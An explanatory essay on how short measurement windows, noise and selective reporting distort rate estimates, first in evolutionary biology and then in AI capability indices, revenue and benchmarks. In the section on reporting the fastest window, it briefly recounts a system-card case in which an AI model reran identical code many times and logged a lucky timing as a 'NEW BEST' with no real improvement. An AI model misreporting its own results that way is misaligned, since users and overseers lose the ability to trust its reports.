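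The last row shows most clearly that a declining rate need not have a biological explanation. It covers changes within a generation, which reflect such things as the removal of large fish and the effects of the environment on growth, rather than inherited change between generations. The rates still fall as the interval lengthens, and the slope does not differ significantly from the −1 expected if the amount of change were unrelated to the length of the interval.

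De Lisle and Svensson's figure of more than 99% needs more caution. It comes from only six points, one for each dataset, and drops from 99.5% to 39% without the body-size data. Their measure, the covariance of rate and time, also grows with the range of intervals in a dataset. The slope, which corrects for that range, varies from −0.24 to −1.31 depending on how change accumulates. The 99.5% therefore does not mean that biology contributes only half a percent to the pattern.

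Their practical advice, which does not depend on that figure, is to plot the amount of change directly against time and look for breakpoints where the relation shifts. Time is then on only one axis, so a flat relation does not look like a steep decline.

But a flat line also needs an explanation. Harmon and colleagues point out that the standard models of drift, mutation and diversification all predict that change accumulates with time. If it does not, either errors obscure the accumulation or the models leave out something important about evolution, and calling the declining rate an artifact does not settle which.

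Hunt (2007), in *Rates of Phenotypic Evolution*, tried to remove the arithmetic effect of interval length by using a different measure. In a random walk, the square of the change grows in proportion to time, so a rate based on squared change stays the same over every interval. When Hunt applied a measure built on this principle to a large set of fossil series, the rates were still higher over shorter intervals, and he concluded that the pattern is "not simply a statistical artifact". The populations had changed less over long intervals than a random walk based on their short-term changes would predict. He suggested that stabilizing selection, which favours individuals near the average, had limited the change. Any measurement error left in the data would also make rates higher over short intervals, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well the method removes that error.

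*Fluctuating selection* also treats the flat line as evidence of stabilizing selection, in this case around an optimum that moves very slowly. Rolland and colleagues list other biological explanations. Some traits have limits that matter only in the long run. For example, a position in a DNA sequence can hold only four letters, so later mutations there may overwrite earlier ones. Selection may also push a population back and forth. A biologist can observe these changes from year to year, but in fossils they appear only as variation within a population. Another explanation, which Gould also favoured, is that many local changes disappear when populations die out or merge.

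*Three modes of evolution?* (Hansen 2024) gives the most ambitious biological account. The slope is close to −1 in fossil series but moves to about −½ over still longer periods, the value expected for a random walk. Hansen argues that simple models of a single trait cannot easily explain this shift and that evolution must work differently on different timescales. He proposes three modes, with a slope near 0 over a few generations, −1 over intermediate intervals and −½ over the longest.

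De Lisle and Svensson tested this proposal on the body-size data. A model with two breakpoints gave slopes of −0.72, −1.19 and −0.23, all significantly different from the predicted values, and a model with seven breakpoints fitted better still. They found no strong support for exactly three modes. The middle slope is the steepest, as in Hansen's proposal, and measurement error would make the first slope too steep. The test is stronger evidence against the precise numbers than against the idea that change accumulates differently over different timescales.

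The two sides are closer than the word "artifact" suggests. De Lisle and Svensson accept that evolutionary processes must help produce the pattern, and note that lineages have often changed far less over long periods than drift alone would predict. Nobody seriously disputes the arithmetic. The two sides disagree about how much of the shortfall in accumulated change is real, and whether the pattern has the same cause in traits, DNA and numbers of species. Rolland and colleagues think the similarity across all three points to a common biological process, a common bias, or both. De Lisle and Svensson find no consistent relation between change and time that would need a common explanation.

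In an early paper, *Uncorrelated change produces the apparent dependence of evolutionary rate on interval*, Sheets and Mitchell (2001) examined seven published datasets and found no significant correlation between change and elapsed time in five of them. They called the steep decline in rates an artifact of plotting a ratio against its denominator. But they thought the lack of correlation itself most likely had a biological cause: evolution is discontinuous, so the small changes visible from one generation to the next do not simply add up to the large ones.

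## How does change in bursts affect a measured rate?

Sheets and Mitchell's suggestion that evolution is discontinuous is part of an older dispute among paleontologists, who have argued since 1972 about how often fossil lineages change in short bursts. If most change happens in bursts, a rate measured across a burst will be far above the long-run average, and a rate measured between bursts will be far below it.

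### Gradualism and punctuated equilibria

The dispute began when Eldredge and Gould, in *Punctuated Equilibria*, attacked a view they called phyletic gradualism, which holds that a new species arises when most or all of an ancestral population changes slowly and evenly. The fossils should then form a long series of intermediates, each barely different from the one before. If a series broke off and resumed with a different form, gradualists assumed that part of the record was missing. Darwin had made the same argument in 1859 and conceded that anyone who rejected his view of the imperfect record would rightly reject his whole theory.

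Eldredge and Gould started from a theory of how living species form, in which a small population becomes isolated at the edge of its species' range and evolves quickly there. If it later spreads, a paleontologist digging in the ancestral range will find the old species hardly changing and then the new one appearing fully formed. Fossil sequences that show gradual change should therefore be rare, and "many breaks in the fossil record are real". These bursts of evolution are brief only compared with the life of a species, which typically lasts millions of years.

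Eldredge and Gould also complained that gradualism had become almost impossible to refute. One of their examples was Neef's 1970 study of fossil snails, which found an abrupt change in the lineage. Neef cited no evidence from the rocks for a gap but still thought a pause in deposition was the likely cause. He said only that he could not entirely exclude migration from a nearby population.

However, gaps in the record can make steady evolution look like a jump, as the gradualists argued. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* simulated limestone deposits and found that the time between neighbouring samples could range from less than a thousand years to more than half a million. A lineage evolving at a steady pace would therefore change over 500 times as much across the longest gaps as across the shortest.

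The dispute soon grew well beyond the shape of fossil series. In *Did Darwin get it right?*, in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith separated a minimum claim about the fossil record from a maximum claim about evolutionary theory. Pennell, Harmon and Uyeda (2014), in *Is there room for punctuated equilibrium in macroevolution?*, divided the dispute into four questions: whether evolution is gradual or pulsed, whether traits change mainly when species split, whether the changes at a split are adaptive, and how much selection among species matters. Only the answer to the first question directly affects a measured rate.

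### A smooth line from uneven change

Temporal scaling became part of the dispute because Gingerich's line is continuous from single generations to millions of generations. Gingerich argued that evolution happens from one generation to the next, and that the patterns seen over longer times reflect this process. Others also took the line as evidence that large-scale evolution is just small-scale evolution continued for longer.

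Gingerich checked how the slope behaves when the process is known, using an experiment on mice by the geneticist Douglas Falconer. For 23 generations, Falconer bred six lineages for large size, six for small size and six without selection. The slopes of rate against interval were −0.24 for the large mice, −0.15 for the small ones and −0.84 for the unselected ones. The fossil slope of about −0.9 is much closer to the slope for the unselected mice, which had no sustained direction of change.

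The mice show that the slope carries some information about direction, but a smooth line does not show that change was smooth. Suppose that a lineage changes by one standard deviation in its first 1,000 generations and then does not change again through generation one million. Measured from the start, its rate is 0.001 standard deviations per generation over 1,000 generations, 0.0001 over 10,000 and 0.000001 over a million. On log axes these points lie on a straight line with a slope of −1, although all the change happened in the first 1,000 generations. Sheets and Mitchell objected to the argument from continuity for this kind of reason.

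### Comparing models of fossil sequences

Successive samples from a single lineage provide a better test. Gene Hunt, a paleobiologist at the Smithsonian Institution, compares how well several statistical models fit each series. The main models are stasis, a random walk, and directional change, which he models as a random walk whose average step is not zero.

For each model, Hunt calculates the likelihood L, which is the probability of the data under the best-fitting parameter values. A model with more parameters can fit better merely because it is more flexible, so he uses a score that penalises them:

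AIC = 2K − 2 ln L,

where K is the number of parameters and a lower score is better. (He uses a version with a correction for short series.)

Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, applied this approach to 251 series from 53 lineages, ranging from single-celled plankton to mammals. Each series had between six and 114 samples. Hunt, in *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, gives the shares that each model fitted best:

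| Model | Share of series |
|---|---|
| Directional change | 5% |
| Random walk | 49% |
| Stasis | 46% |

Under gradualism, we would expect sustained directional change, but this pattern was the best fit for only about one series in 20. Hunt saw this as support for a key claim of punctuated equilibria. He also suggested that directional change may be too brief to show up in samples taken so far apart. The review *Approaches to Macroevolution* likewise reports that sustained directional change is the rarest pattern, although every pattern and many mixtures occur.

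The exact shares are uncertain. On average, sampling error accounted for 44% of the variance in Hunt's series. His models allow for such error, but *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* (Ergon, 2026) found that realistic errors make the variance of the steps extremely difficult to estimate. The estimate often comes out negative, which a variance can't be, so researchers have to set it to zero. As a result, they may overestimate or underestimate directional change.

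The three models also don't account for bursts, because each applies one set of rules to the whole series. *Gradual or pulsed evolution* (Hunt, 2008) therefore divided series into segments and fitted a separate model to each segment. Hunt tried this on three cases that other researchers had explained by punctuated change.

One was a trilobite, *Flexicalymene*, whose tail gained rings over roughly two million years. One paleontologist had described the change as pulsed, while another had cited the same fossils as an example of gradual change. In Hunt's comparison, a model with one jump received 51% of the support, a random walk 38% and directional change 12%. The jump model's lead was too small to settle the question.

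The other cases were also mixed. The plankton species *Pseudocubus vema* had one sudden increase in size and later switched to a random walk. *Globorotalia*, another kind of plankton, went through a period of stasis, then a period of faster change with no built-in direction, then stasis again.

Whether a change looks like a burst also depends on how often researchers sample it. Hunt reanalysed about 5,000 fossil sticklebacks from a population that had lost much of its armour. The lake's sediment formed a countable layer each year, which allowed samples 250 years apart. Earlier tests had found no directional selection, but a model in which the population evolved toward a new optimum, quickly at first and then more slowly, fit the fossils much better than a random walk did. Hunt notes that the same change would have looked like a jump between two samples if they had been further apart. Pennell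 and colleagues point out that coarse sampling can also make repeated bursts look gradual.

### Bounded change and rare lasting shifts

Model comparisons across many lineages address a different question: how much change builds up over a given time. In *Resolving the Paradox of Stasis*, Estes and Arnold (2007) used 2,639 measurements compiled by Gingerich, covering intervals from one to ten million generations. They drew a boundary that should contain 99% of such data and checked whether each of six models' predictions stayed inside it. They took realistic values for heritability, selection and population size mostly from studies of living populations.

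In five of the models, natural selection favours an optimum, which is the trait value with the highest fitness.

| Model | Fit to the data |
|---|---|
| Genetic drift without selection | Too little change over short intervals, too much over long ones |
| Optimum wanders as a random walk | Too little change over short intervals, too much over long ones |
| Optimum fluctuates around a fixed value | Too little change, unless the fluctuations are large enough to cause extinction |
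| Optimum moves at a steady pace | Too little change over short intervals, far too much over long ones |
| Population crosses by chance to a neighbouring optimum | Reasonable only in small populations, of about 200 to 750 |
| Optimum moves once and then stays put | Good over all intervals |

Drift predicts far too much change over long periods. With a heritability of 0.4 and an effective population size of 1,000, the typical change after t generations is √(0.4 × t / 1,000) standard deviations, or 0.02 after one generation and 20 after a million. The fossil and modern data together imply an average of only 0.84 standard deviations per million generations. A steadily moving optimum fits the data even worse. At its best-fitting speed, 0.0001 standard deviations per generation, it moves 0.001 in ten generations and 100 in a million. Estes and Arnold took this as a refutation of strict gradualism.

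The model in which the optimum moves once succeeded for moves of about 0.3 to 6 standard deviations. But Estes and Arnold do not think the optimum moved only once in ten million generations. It could have moved many times within the same limits, and the net change would have been about the same. Their result is therefore good evidence that change is bounded, but it does not show that the change came in one burst. *Fluctuating selection* argues that the rejection of a wandering optimum applies only to a pure random walk, and that an optimum whose fluctuations grow more slowly with time does fit individual fossil series.

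Bounded change alone cannot explain how body size evolves, because animals eventually diverge a great deal. In *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011) combined nearly 8,000 measurements of body size from historical studies, fossils and comparisons between species, covering up to 360 million years. They tested which models could explain why differences in size build up only after about a million years. The best-fitting model combined bounded fluctuations with rare bursts of substantial, lasting change. They suggest that a burst occurs when a lineage moves into a new way of life that suits a different range of body sizes.

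Oregon State University, where Uyeda worked, illustrated the result with human height. People are two or three inches taller than they were 200 years ago, but that does not mean they will be two or three feet taller in 2,000 years.

A much larger study, *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts* (Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade, 2026), has since supported the idea of rare shifts. It analysed body size in 21,374 vertebrate species and found 2,408 large shifts, in about 5.9% of the branches of the evolutionary trees. When its model allowed for shifts, the variance assigned to a random walk fell about fourfold, so shifts may account for up to 75% of the divergence otherwise attributed to a simple random walk.

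The size of the shifts rose with the length of the branch at first and then levelled off. Once the size levels off, longer branches give lower rates. Pagel and his colleagues think most shifts were single events, which would explain the levelling off, but they cannot rule out gradual change within each branch.

Other work with evolutionary trees supports a more gradualist reading. *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism* found that directional changes in mammals accumulated in proportion to the number of lineages, with about one change for every eight lineages. Changes can occur at a steady rate even when each one is abrupt.

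Thomas Hansen, one of Uyeda's co-authors, proposed three modes of evolution in *Three modes of evolution?*. He drew the stronger conclusion that researchers cannot extrapolate from small-scale to large-scale evolution. But De Lisle and Svensson found no strong support for three modes in the body-size data. They add that rates for sexual traits fall steeply even over a few generations, where Hansen's proposal predicts a slope near zero. The pattern of bounded change followed by lasting divergence has better support and does not require exactly three modes.

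### The arithmetic of a jump

Suppose an index rises steadily by 9 points a year and also jumps by 6 points on the same date each year. It gains 15 points in any full year, so its long-run rate is 15 points a year.

The steady growth adds 1.5 points in two months, so a two-month window that contains the 6-point jump shows a gain of 7.5 points, or 45 points a year. A two-month window without the jump shows 9 points a year. If an analyst divides the year into six two-month windows, one shows a rate of 45 and five show 9, and their average is the true rate, (45 + 5 × 9) / 6 = 15 points a year.

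The same holds for other short windows. If a window lasts w years, where w is at most one, the measured rate is 9 + 6/w when the window contains the jump. A share w of all possible windows contains the jump, so the average rate is 9 + w × 6/w, or 15.

| Window | Share containing the jump | Rate with the jump | Rate without it | Average over all windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 in 12 | 81 | 9 | 15 |
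| 2 months | 1 in 6 | 45 | 9 | 15 |
| 6 months | 1 in 2 | 21 | 9 | 15 |
| 12 months | all | 15 | – | 15 |

Short windows therefore do not inflate the rate on average. The index never falls, so ignoring the direction of change does not inflate the rate here. A two-month window picked at random will usually give a rate that is too low.

A short window gives a misleading rate when someone chooses it because it contains a jump. An analyst who waits for a jump, then measures the rate over the two months that include it, will always get 45 points a year, three times the true rate. Under milder selection, if half of the published two-month windows contain a jump instead of one in six, the published rates will still average 27 points a year.

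When every window contains the jump, the formula 9 + 6/w has the same form as O'Meara and Beaulieu's model of measurement error, so the shape of the curve alone is not enough to tell an error from a real jump.

A jump also distorts the rate if we fit a line instead of joining the endpoints. With many evenly spaced measurements, the jump's contribution to the fitted slope is 6a(1 − a) times its contribution to the endpoint rate, where a is the jump's position as a fraction of the window. A jump in the middle of a two-month window gives a fitted rate of 63 points a year, compared with an endpoint rate of 45. A jump nine-tenths of the way through gives a fitted rate of only about 28. The fitted rate can therefore rise for a while as new data extend the window, even without another jump.

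Real jumps rarely come on a fixed date. If they arrive at random, but still once a year on average, about 37% of one-year windows contain none and give a rate of 9 points a year. For a window of w years, the typical error in the rate is 6/√w points a year, which is about 15 for a two-month window, 6 for one year and 2 for nine years. The average rate over all windows is still 15 points a year, but an analyst needs a window with several jumps to get close to it.

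### A jump or a change of slope

A jump raises a quantity's level once, while a change of slope raises its rate of growth from then on. Pennell and colleagues draw this distinction for models of evolution. In a burst model, a trait's value jumps once and the background rate stays the same, whereas in a rate-shift model a new rate applies after the shift.

Suppose the index has just gained 7.5 points in two months. It may have jumped by 6 points while its steady growth continued at 9 points a year, or its steady growth may have risen to 45 points a year. The table shows the total gain in each case, assuming no other jump follows within the year.

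| Months since the start | Gain after one jump | Gain after a change of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 22.5 |
| 12 | 15 | 45 |

With readings only at the start and after two months, a single jump and faster steady progress fit the data equally well. Readings in between would help if they were precise enough to show whether the change happened all at once. But an AI capability index gets new readings mainly when companies release new models, so there may be none in between. Analysts of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview faced this ambiguity.

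From the second month on, the two paths separate by 3 points a month. If each reading has a typical error of 2 points, one more month of data may not be enough to tell them apart, but four more months, which widen the gap to 12 points, almost certainly will be. A smaller change of slope takes longer to detect. If the growth rate had risen from 9 to only 15 points a year, the total gain after a year would be 15 points, the same as after one jump. After two years, the total would be 30 points with the faster growth rate and 24 with the jump.

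The jumps may also become more frequent. If they came twice a year instead of once, the long-run rate would rise from 15 points a year to 21. But when jumps arrive at random, two often fall close together by chance, so the first few closely spaced jumps would be weak evidence that the long-run rate had changed.

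## Do short windows inflate estimates of AI progress?

Short intervals inflate estimated rates of evolution partly because researchers drop the sign of each change, so a fall counts the same as a rise. AI measures mostly move in one direction, and analysts keep the sign when a score falls. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 on the ECI, the May version 143.0 and the June version 145.8. The annualised rate is −16 points for the first step and +34 for the second. Weighted by the length of each step, these average 6.7 points a year, the same as the rate from March to June.

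A short window fixed in advance therefore gives a noisy estimate of AI progress, but not one that is too high on average. Estimates become inflated when analysts choose among noisy rates after seeing them, or restate the rates in a form that magnifies the noise.

### A steady trend with random errors

Suppose that a capability score grows by g points a year and that every reading contains a random error:

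score = g × t + error.

An analyst reads the score at the start and end of a window of T years, with errors e₁ and e₂. The measured rate is

g + (e₂ − e₁) / T.

If the errors average zero, the second term does too, so the measured rate averages g however short the window is. Only its spread depends on T. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of s, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × s, so the measured rate has a standard deviation of √2 × s / T.

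A worked example uses growth of 15 points a year and an error of 2 points per score, which are close to the ECI's values. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. The record-setting models scatter around the trend line by only about 1.2 points, so the example's 2-point error is probably somewhat too large.

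| Window | Standard deviation of the measured rate | Average measured rate | Average rate of the fastest window in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 17 | 15 | 43 |
| 6 months | 5.7 | 15 | 21 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 15 | 17 |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 15 | 15 |

A rate measured over two months has a 19% chance of being negative and the same chance of exceeding 30 points a year, twice the true rate. Over two years, the measured rate falls between about 12 and 18 points a year in 95% of cases. If the analyst ignored the minus signs, as studies of evolution do, the two-month rates would average 18.5 points a year instead of 15.

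An estimated rate is unbiased only if the errors have the same average at both ends of the window, so that any bias cancels out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) may involve a changing bias. It uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, whose scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that since October 2025 the AECI had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One of METR's two explanations is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. A starting score that is 2 points too low adds 12 points a year to a rate measured over two months, but only 2 to a rate measured over one year.

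Fitting a line to several readings reduces the noise. For n evenly spaced readings, the variance of the fitted slope is approximately

12 × s² / (n × T²).

With a reading every two months for two years, n is 13 and the standard deviation is about 1 point a year, compared with 1.4 for the endpoints alone. (The approximation is poor for very small n. With two readings, the fitted line is simply the line that joins them.)

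Lengthening the window also reduces the variance indirectly, because a longer window usually contains more models. If n grows in proportion to T, the variance is proportional to 1/T³, so halving the window makes the standard deviation about 2.8 times as large. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models in 21 months, or about one every 53 days. A two-month window usually contains only one or two of them, too few for fitting a line to reduce the error.

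### Reporting the fastest window

Two years contain twelve two-month windows. If an analyst measures all twelve and reports the fastest, the noise no longer averages out. The largest of twelve independent, normally distributed values lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the fastest window averages 15 + 1.63 × 17, or about 43 points a year. The slowest averages −13. (Neighbouring windows share a reading, so they are not truly independent, which raises the first figure slightly.)

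The last column of the table falls from 43 to 15 as the window lengthens, even though growth never changed and the analyst kept every sign. The search for the fastest window causes this fall, though it looks like Gingerich's pattern.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its tests of the model, describes a small-scale case of the same selection. A user asked the model to make some code run faster. After finishing the real work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code. It noted a stable median time of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a lucky run of 7.473 as "NEW BEST", although the code had not improved.

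An analyst can pick a fast window without meaning to. People tend to ask whether progress has sped up when a model has just surprised them, so the window ends at an unusually high score. Todd asked this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* because Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 and announced Mythos Preview two months later.

Suppose an analyst measures the rate only when error has raised the latest score by at least 2 points, or one standard deviation. The average error in those scores is about 3 points, which adds 18 points a year to a two-month rate, 3 to a one-year rate and 1.5 to a two-year rate. The added amount is a constant divided by the length of the window, the same h/t term that O'Meara and Beaulieu fitted to rates of evolution. The same error adds only about 0.6 points a year to the slope of a line fitted to 13 readings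 over two years, because the slope also depends on the other 12 readings.

Todd allowed for this by treating Mythos Preview as a single data point that should hardly move the best guess about the trend, and concluded that it was too early to tell. Anthropic checked more formally, recalculating the scores at each earlier release using only the data available on that date, to see whether every new model had seemed to break the trend when it came out. If most of them had, the apparent break at Mythos Preview would have meant little.

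### Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data

A breakpoint divides a record into an early and a late window, and the slope ratio compares their slopes. The breakpoint also sets the length of the late window, which is usually shorter and noisier than the early one.

Anthropic tried three breakpoints on the AECI, at the three models before Mythos Preview, and reported slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the two extremes:

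| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The early slope is almost the same in both rows because it covers years of data. When the breakpoint moves forward by less than three months, the late slope covers only two months and more than doubles.

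Anthropic reported the whole range. An analyst who reported only the steepest result would find an acceleration in the worked case, even though the true rate is constant. Suppose readings come every two months, and the analyst can start the late window two, four or six months before the last reading. If the analyst fits a line to each window and keeps the steepest, the late slope averages 22.5 points a year, 1.5 times the true rate.

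Small differences in the slope ratio produce very large differences in a forecast. Forecasting AI Futures applied a threefold speed-up, the middle of Anthropic's range, to METR's time horizons, which it put at one doubling every three months. This shortened the doubling time to one month, and the full range of slope ratios gave 1.6 to 0.7 months. Over seven months, a doubling time of 1.6 months means about 20-fold growth, and 0.7 months means about 1,000-fold. The essay presents the one-month doubling time as hypothetical and unlikely.

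The breakpoint matters less when both windows are long. Epoch AI has published two analyses of the ECI with different starting dates and breakpoints. The earlier one used data from December 2021 onward, put the break in April 2024, and found a rate of about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after. The later one used data from 2023 onward and fitted separate lines to the two types of model, finding 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The faster rate is 1.9 times the slower one in the first analysis and 2.3 times in the second. These ratios are much closer together than Anthropic's.

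More data after the breakpoint also helps. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic uses a year of data after October 2025 instead of two months. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, although Bot Mutiny reports that other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Testing a breakpoint on data not used in the fit is one safeguard against choosing it to suit the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, measured how well each predicted the later models, then added one observation and repeated the test. This test exposes curves that bend to follow noise, because they fit past data well but predict later data badly. Epoch AI chose its main measure, prediction error over the next six months, before comparing the curves.

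### Keeping only record-setting models

Most studies of frontier progress include a model only if it scored higher than every earlier model. This removes every decline from the data, including those that are just noise, so it has some of the same effect as ignoring whether each change is a gain or a decline.

The effect is easiest to see when there is no progress. Suppose every model has the same true capability, and scores differ only by the 2-point error. If a new model comes out every two months, the second model has a 50% chance of beating the first. Averaged over both outcomes, the record rises by 1.1 points in those two months, or 6.8 points a year. After two years and 13 models, the record has risen by an average of 3.3 points, or 1.7 a year. The rate measured over two months is therefore four times the rate measured over two years.

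Real progress reduces the problem, because most new models then beat the record because they are better. With true growth of 15 points a year, the record rises at an average of 16.8 points a year over the first two months. But if the analyst measures only from one record to the next, and leaves out two-month periods without a new record, the average is about 21 points a year.

The same pattern appears in Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, which has 12 gaps between consecutive records. The table groups the gaps by length.

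| Gaps | Average length | Average gain | Annualised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shortest | 27 days | 2.4 points | 32 points a year |
| Middle four | 52 days | 1.4 points | 10 points a year |
| Four longest | 80 days | 2.7 points | 12 points a year |

The longest gaps were three times as long as the shortest, but their gains were barely larger. The four shortest gaps have the four highest rates. The extreme case is the 16 days between Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, when the record rose by 2.4 points, a rate of 55 points a year. The 12 rates average 19 points a year, compared with 15 from the first model to the last.

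Two companies may happen to release strong models within weeks of each other. If both models set records, the second must have scored higher, and dividing even a modest gain by a few weeks gives a high rate. Each of these windows ended when a company released a model that beat the record, so its length was not fixed in advance. Twelve windows are too few to measure the relation between length and rate precisely, but this kind of selection would produce a relation in the direction observed.

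The rule can also remove evidence that a jump was temporary. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and Forecasting AI Futures notes that Opus 4.7 fell on the older, slower trend. Its AECI score was lower than Mythos Preview's, so it did not count as a record and Anthropic's method left it out when calculating the slope.

More frequent releases can have a similar effect. Suppose the underlying technology improves steadily by 15 points a year. If companies release a new model once a year, the best available model is six months old on average. If they switch to a release every two months, its average age falls to one month. The switch raises the average best score by five months of growth, or about 6 points, so scores in a window that includes the switch rise faster than the technology improves.

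Counting only record-setting models may inflate individual short-term rates, so Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways. The first kept only record-setting models, and the second kept all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third took the best score available on each day, and the fourth drew a straight line between successive records, which removes the effect of more frequent releases. Epoch AI's main conclusion, that progress had sped up on three of four measures, held in all four versions, so the record-only rule does not explain it.

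### Annualising growth

Annualising divides the error in a score measured in points by the length of the window, but it raises the error to a power for a quantity that grows by multiplication, such as revenue. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, which means it tripled in that quarter (tripling in each of four quarters gives 3⁴ = 81). The table shows this rate alongside his figures for the leading AI companies combined, which exclude Google's Gemini.

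| Revenue | Window | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading companies, 2024 | one year | 3.2-fold | 7.2 months |
| Leading companies, 2025 | one year | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |
| Leading companies, 2026 to date | part of a year, annualised | 8-fold | 4.0 months |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | one quarter, annualised | 81-fold | 1.9 months |

Anthropic's figure of 81 for the quarter is 17 times the industry's 4.7 for 2025, but on a log scale the company's growth was only 2.8 times as steep. It was 1.9 times as steep as Anthropic's own longer-run rate of about tenfold a year.

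Small errors in the quarterly figure greatly change the annualised one. If revenue had grown 2.7-fold in the quarter, annualised growth would be 53-fold instead of 81-fold, and if it had grown 3.3-fold, 119-fold. The 81-fold figure is also a poor guide to growth over the whole year. If Anthropic went back to its tenfold annual pace for the other nine months, revenue would grow about 17-fold in 2026. Todd thinks the quarter's pace is unlikely to last, because there is not enough computing power to serve so many customers.

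Annualised growth factors are also too high on average, even when the analyst fixes the window in advance. If revenue truly grows fourfold a year and each reading is off by about 10%, the annualised growth factor averages 4.04 over one-year windows, 4.7 over three-month windows and 17 over one-month windows. The errors do not cancel, because a high reading raises the factor by more than an equally low reading lowers it. The median stays at four and the average slope on a log scale is still correct, so analysts can avoid this bias by averaging slopes or doublings before converting them to yearly growth.

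Todd's industry figures rise from 3.2 to 4.7 to 8, but the last covers only part of a year. Much of the rise comes from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so as Anthropic's share of the total increases, the total grows faster even if neither company speeds up. That acceleration is real, but it will end when Anthropic makes up most of the total, unless Anthropic speeds up.

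Surveys can produce equally high figures. In February 2026, Anthropic's researchers said that Opus 4.6 made them 2 times as productive at the median and 2.5 times at the mean. For Mythos Preview, the geometric mean was 4 times. Todd describes this as an improvement of about 16-fold a year, which is what a doubling every three months compounds to. Starting from the February mean instead of the median gives growth of 1.6-fold in the quarter, or only 6.6-fold a year. Todd also doubts the researchers' answers, because software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

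### Benchmarks with short lives

A benchmark score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it follows an S-curve as models improve, which is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Researchers have little use for a benchmark that every model fails or every model passes, so they use each benchmark mainly during the steep part, when scores rise fastest.

Ho and colleagues' formula gives the size of the effect. When a model's expected score is p, a small gain in capability raises the score at a rate of α × p × (1 − p), where α is the benchmark's slope. This rate is highest when p is 50%, and about a fifth as high when p is 5% or 95%. Scores on a benchmark can therefore rise faster and then slower while capability improves steadily.

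ARC-AGI has a steep slope, with an α of about 0.2. If the ECI of the best model rises by 15 points a year, its expected score on ARC-AGI changes as follows.

| Part of the curve | Time it takes | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| The midpoint | an instant | 77 |
| 10% to 90% | 17 months | 56 |
| 1% to 99% | 3 years | 33 |

A researcher who started using the benchmark when the best model scored 10% and stopped using it at 90% would report 56 points a year. The rate over the longer period is 33 points a year, although capability improved at the same pace throughout. WeirdML has a gentler slope, and the best model would take about 3.6 years to go from 10% to 90% on it. If capability improved twice as fast, the best model would go from 10% to 90% on each benchmark in half the time.

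Developers retire benchmarks in this way. Anthropic no longer reports its AI research tasks that are scored between 0 and 1, because these tasks do not distinguish recent generations of models. It has kept tasks with no maximum score, such as one that measures how many times faster a model can make a program run.

Combining benchmarks, as the ECI does, largely avoids the problem, because the index estimates capability instead of averaging percentages. But an index still needs tests hard enough for the newest models. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and few were at its level, which made the model's AECI score especially uncertain. This uncertainty affects short windows most, because the newest score is one of the few they contain. METR's time horizons can also grow fast over a window because models are crossing the easy range of two to 30 minutes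 that Nguyen and Fithian found.

Fitting an S-curve can also make progress seem about to end. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one to METR's time horizons for models released up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025. An S-curve is at half its ceiling when it is steepest, so the fit implied that time horizons would level off at a few hours. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Ge and colleagues offered the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a forecast. They fitted it on an ordinary scale instead of a log scale, so the fit depended mostly on the few models with the longest time horizons, nearly all from 2025.

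### Windows that give rates that are too low

Capability records rise in steps, so a window between two releases shows little or no growth. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus took the lead at the end of February 2024 by only 0.3 points, so the measured rate over that window of nearly a year is about 0.3 points a year.

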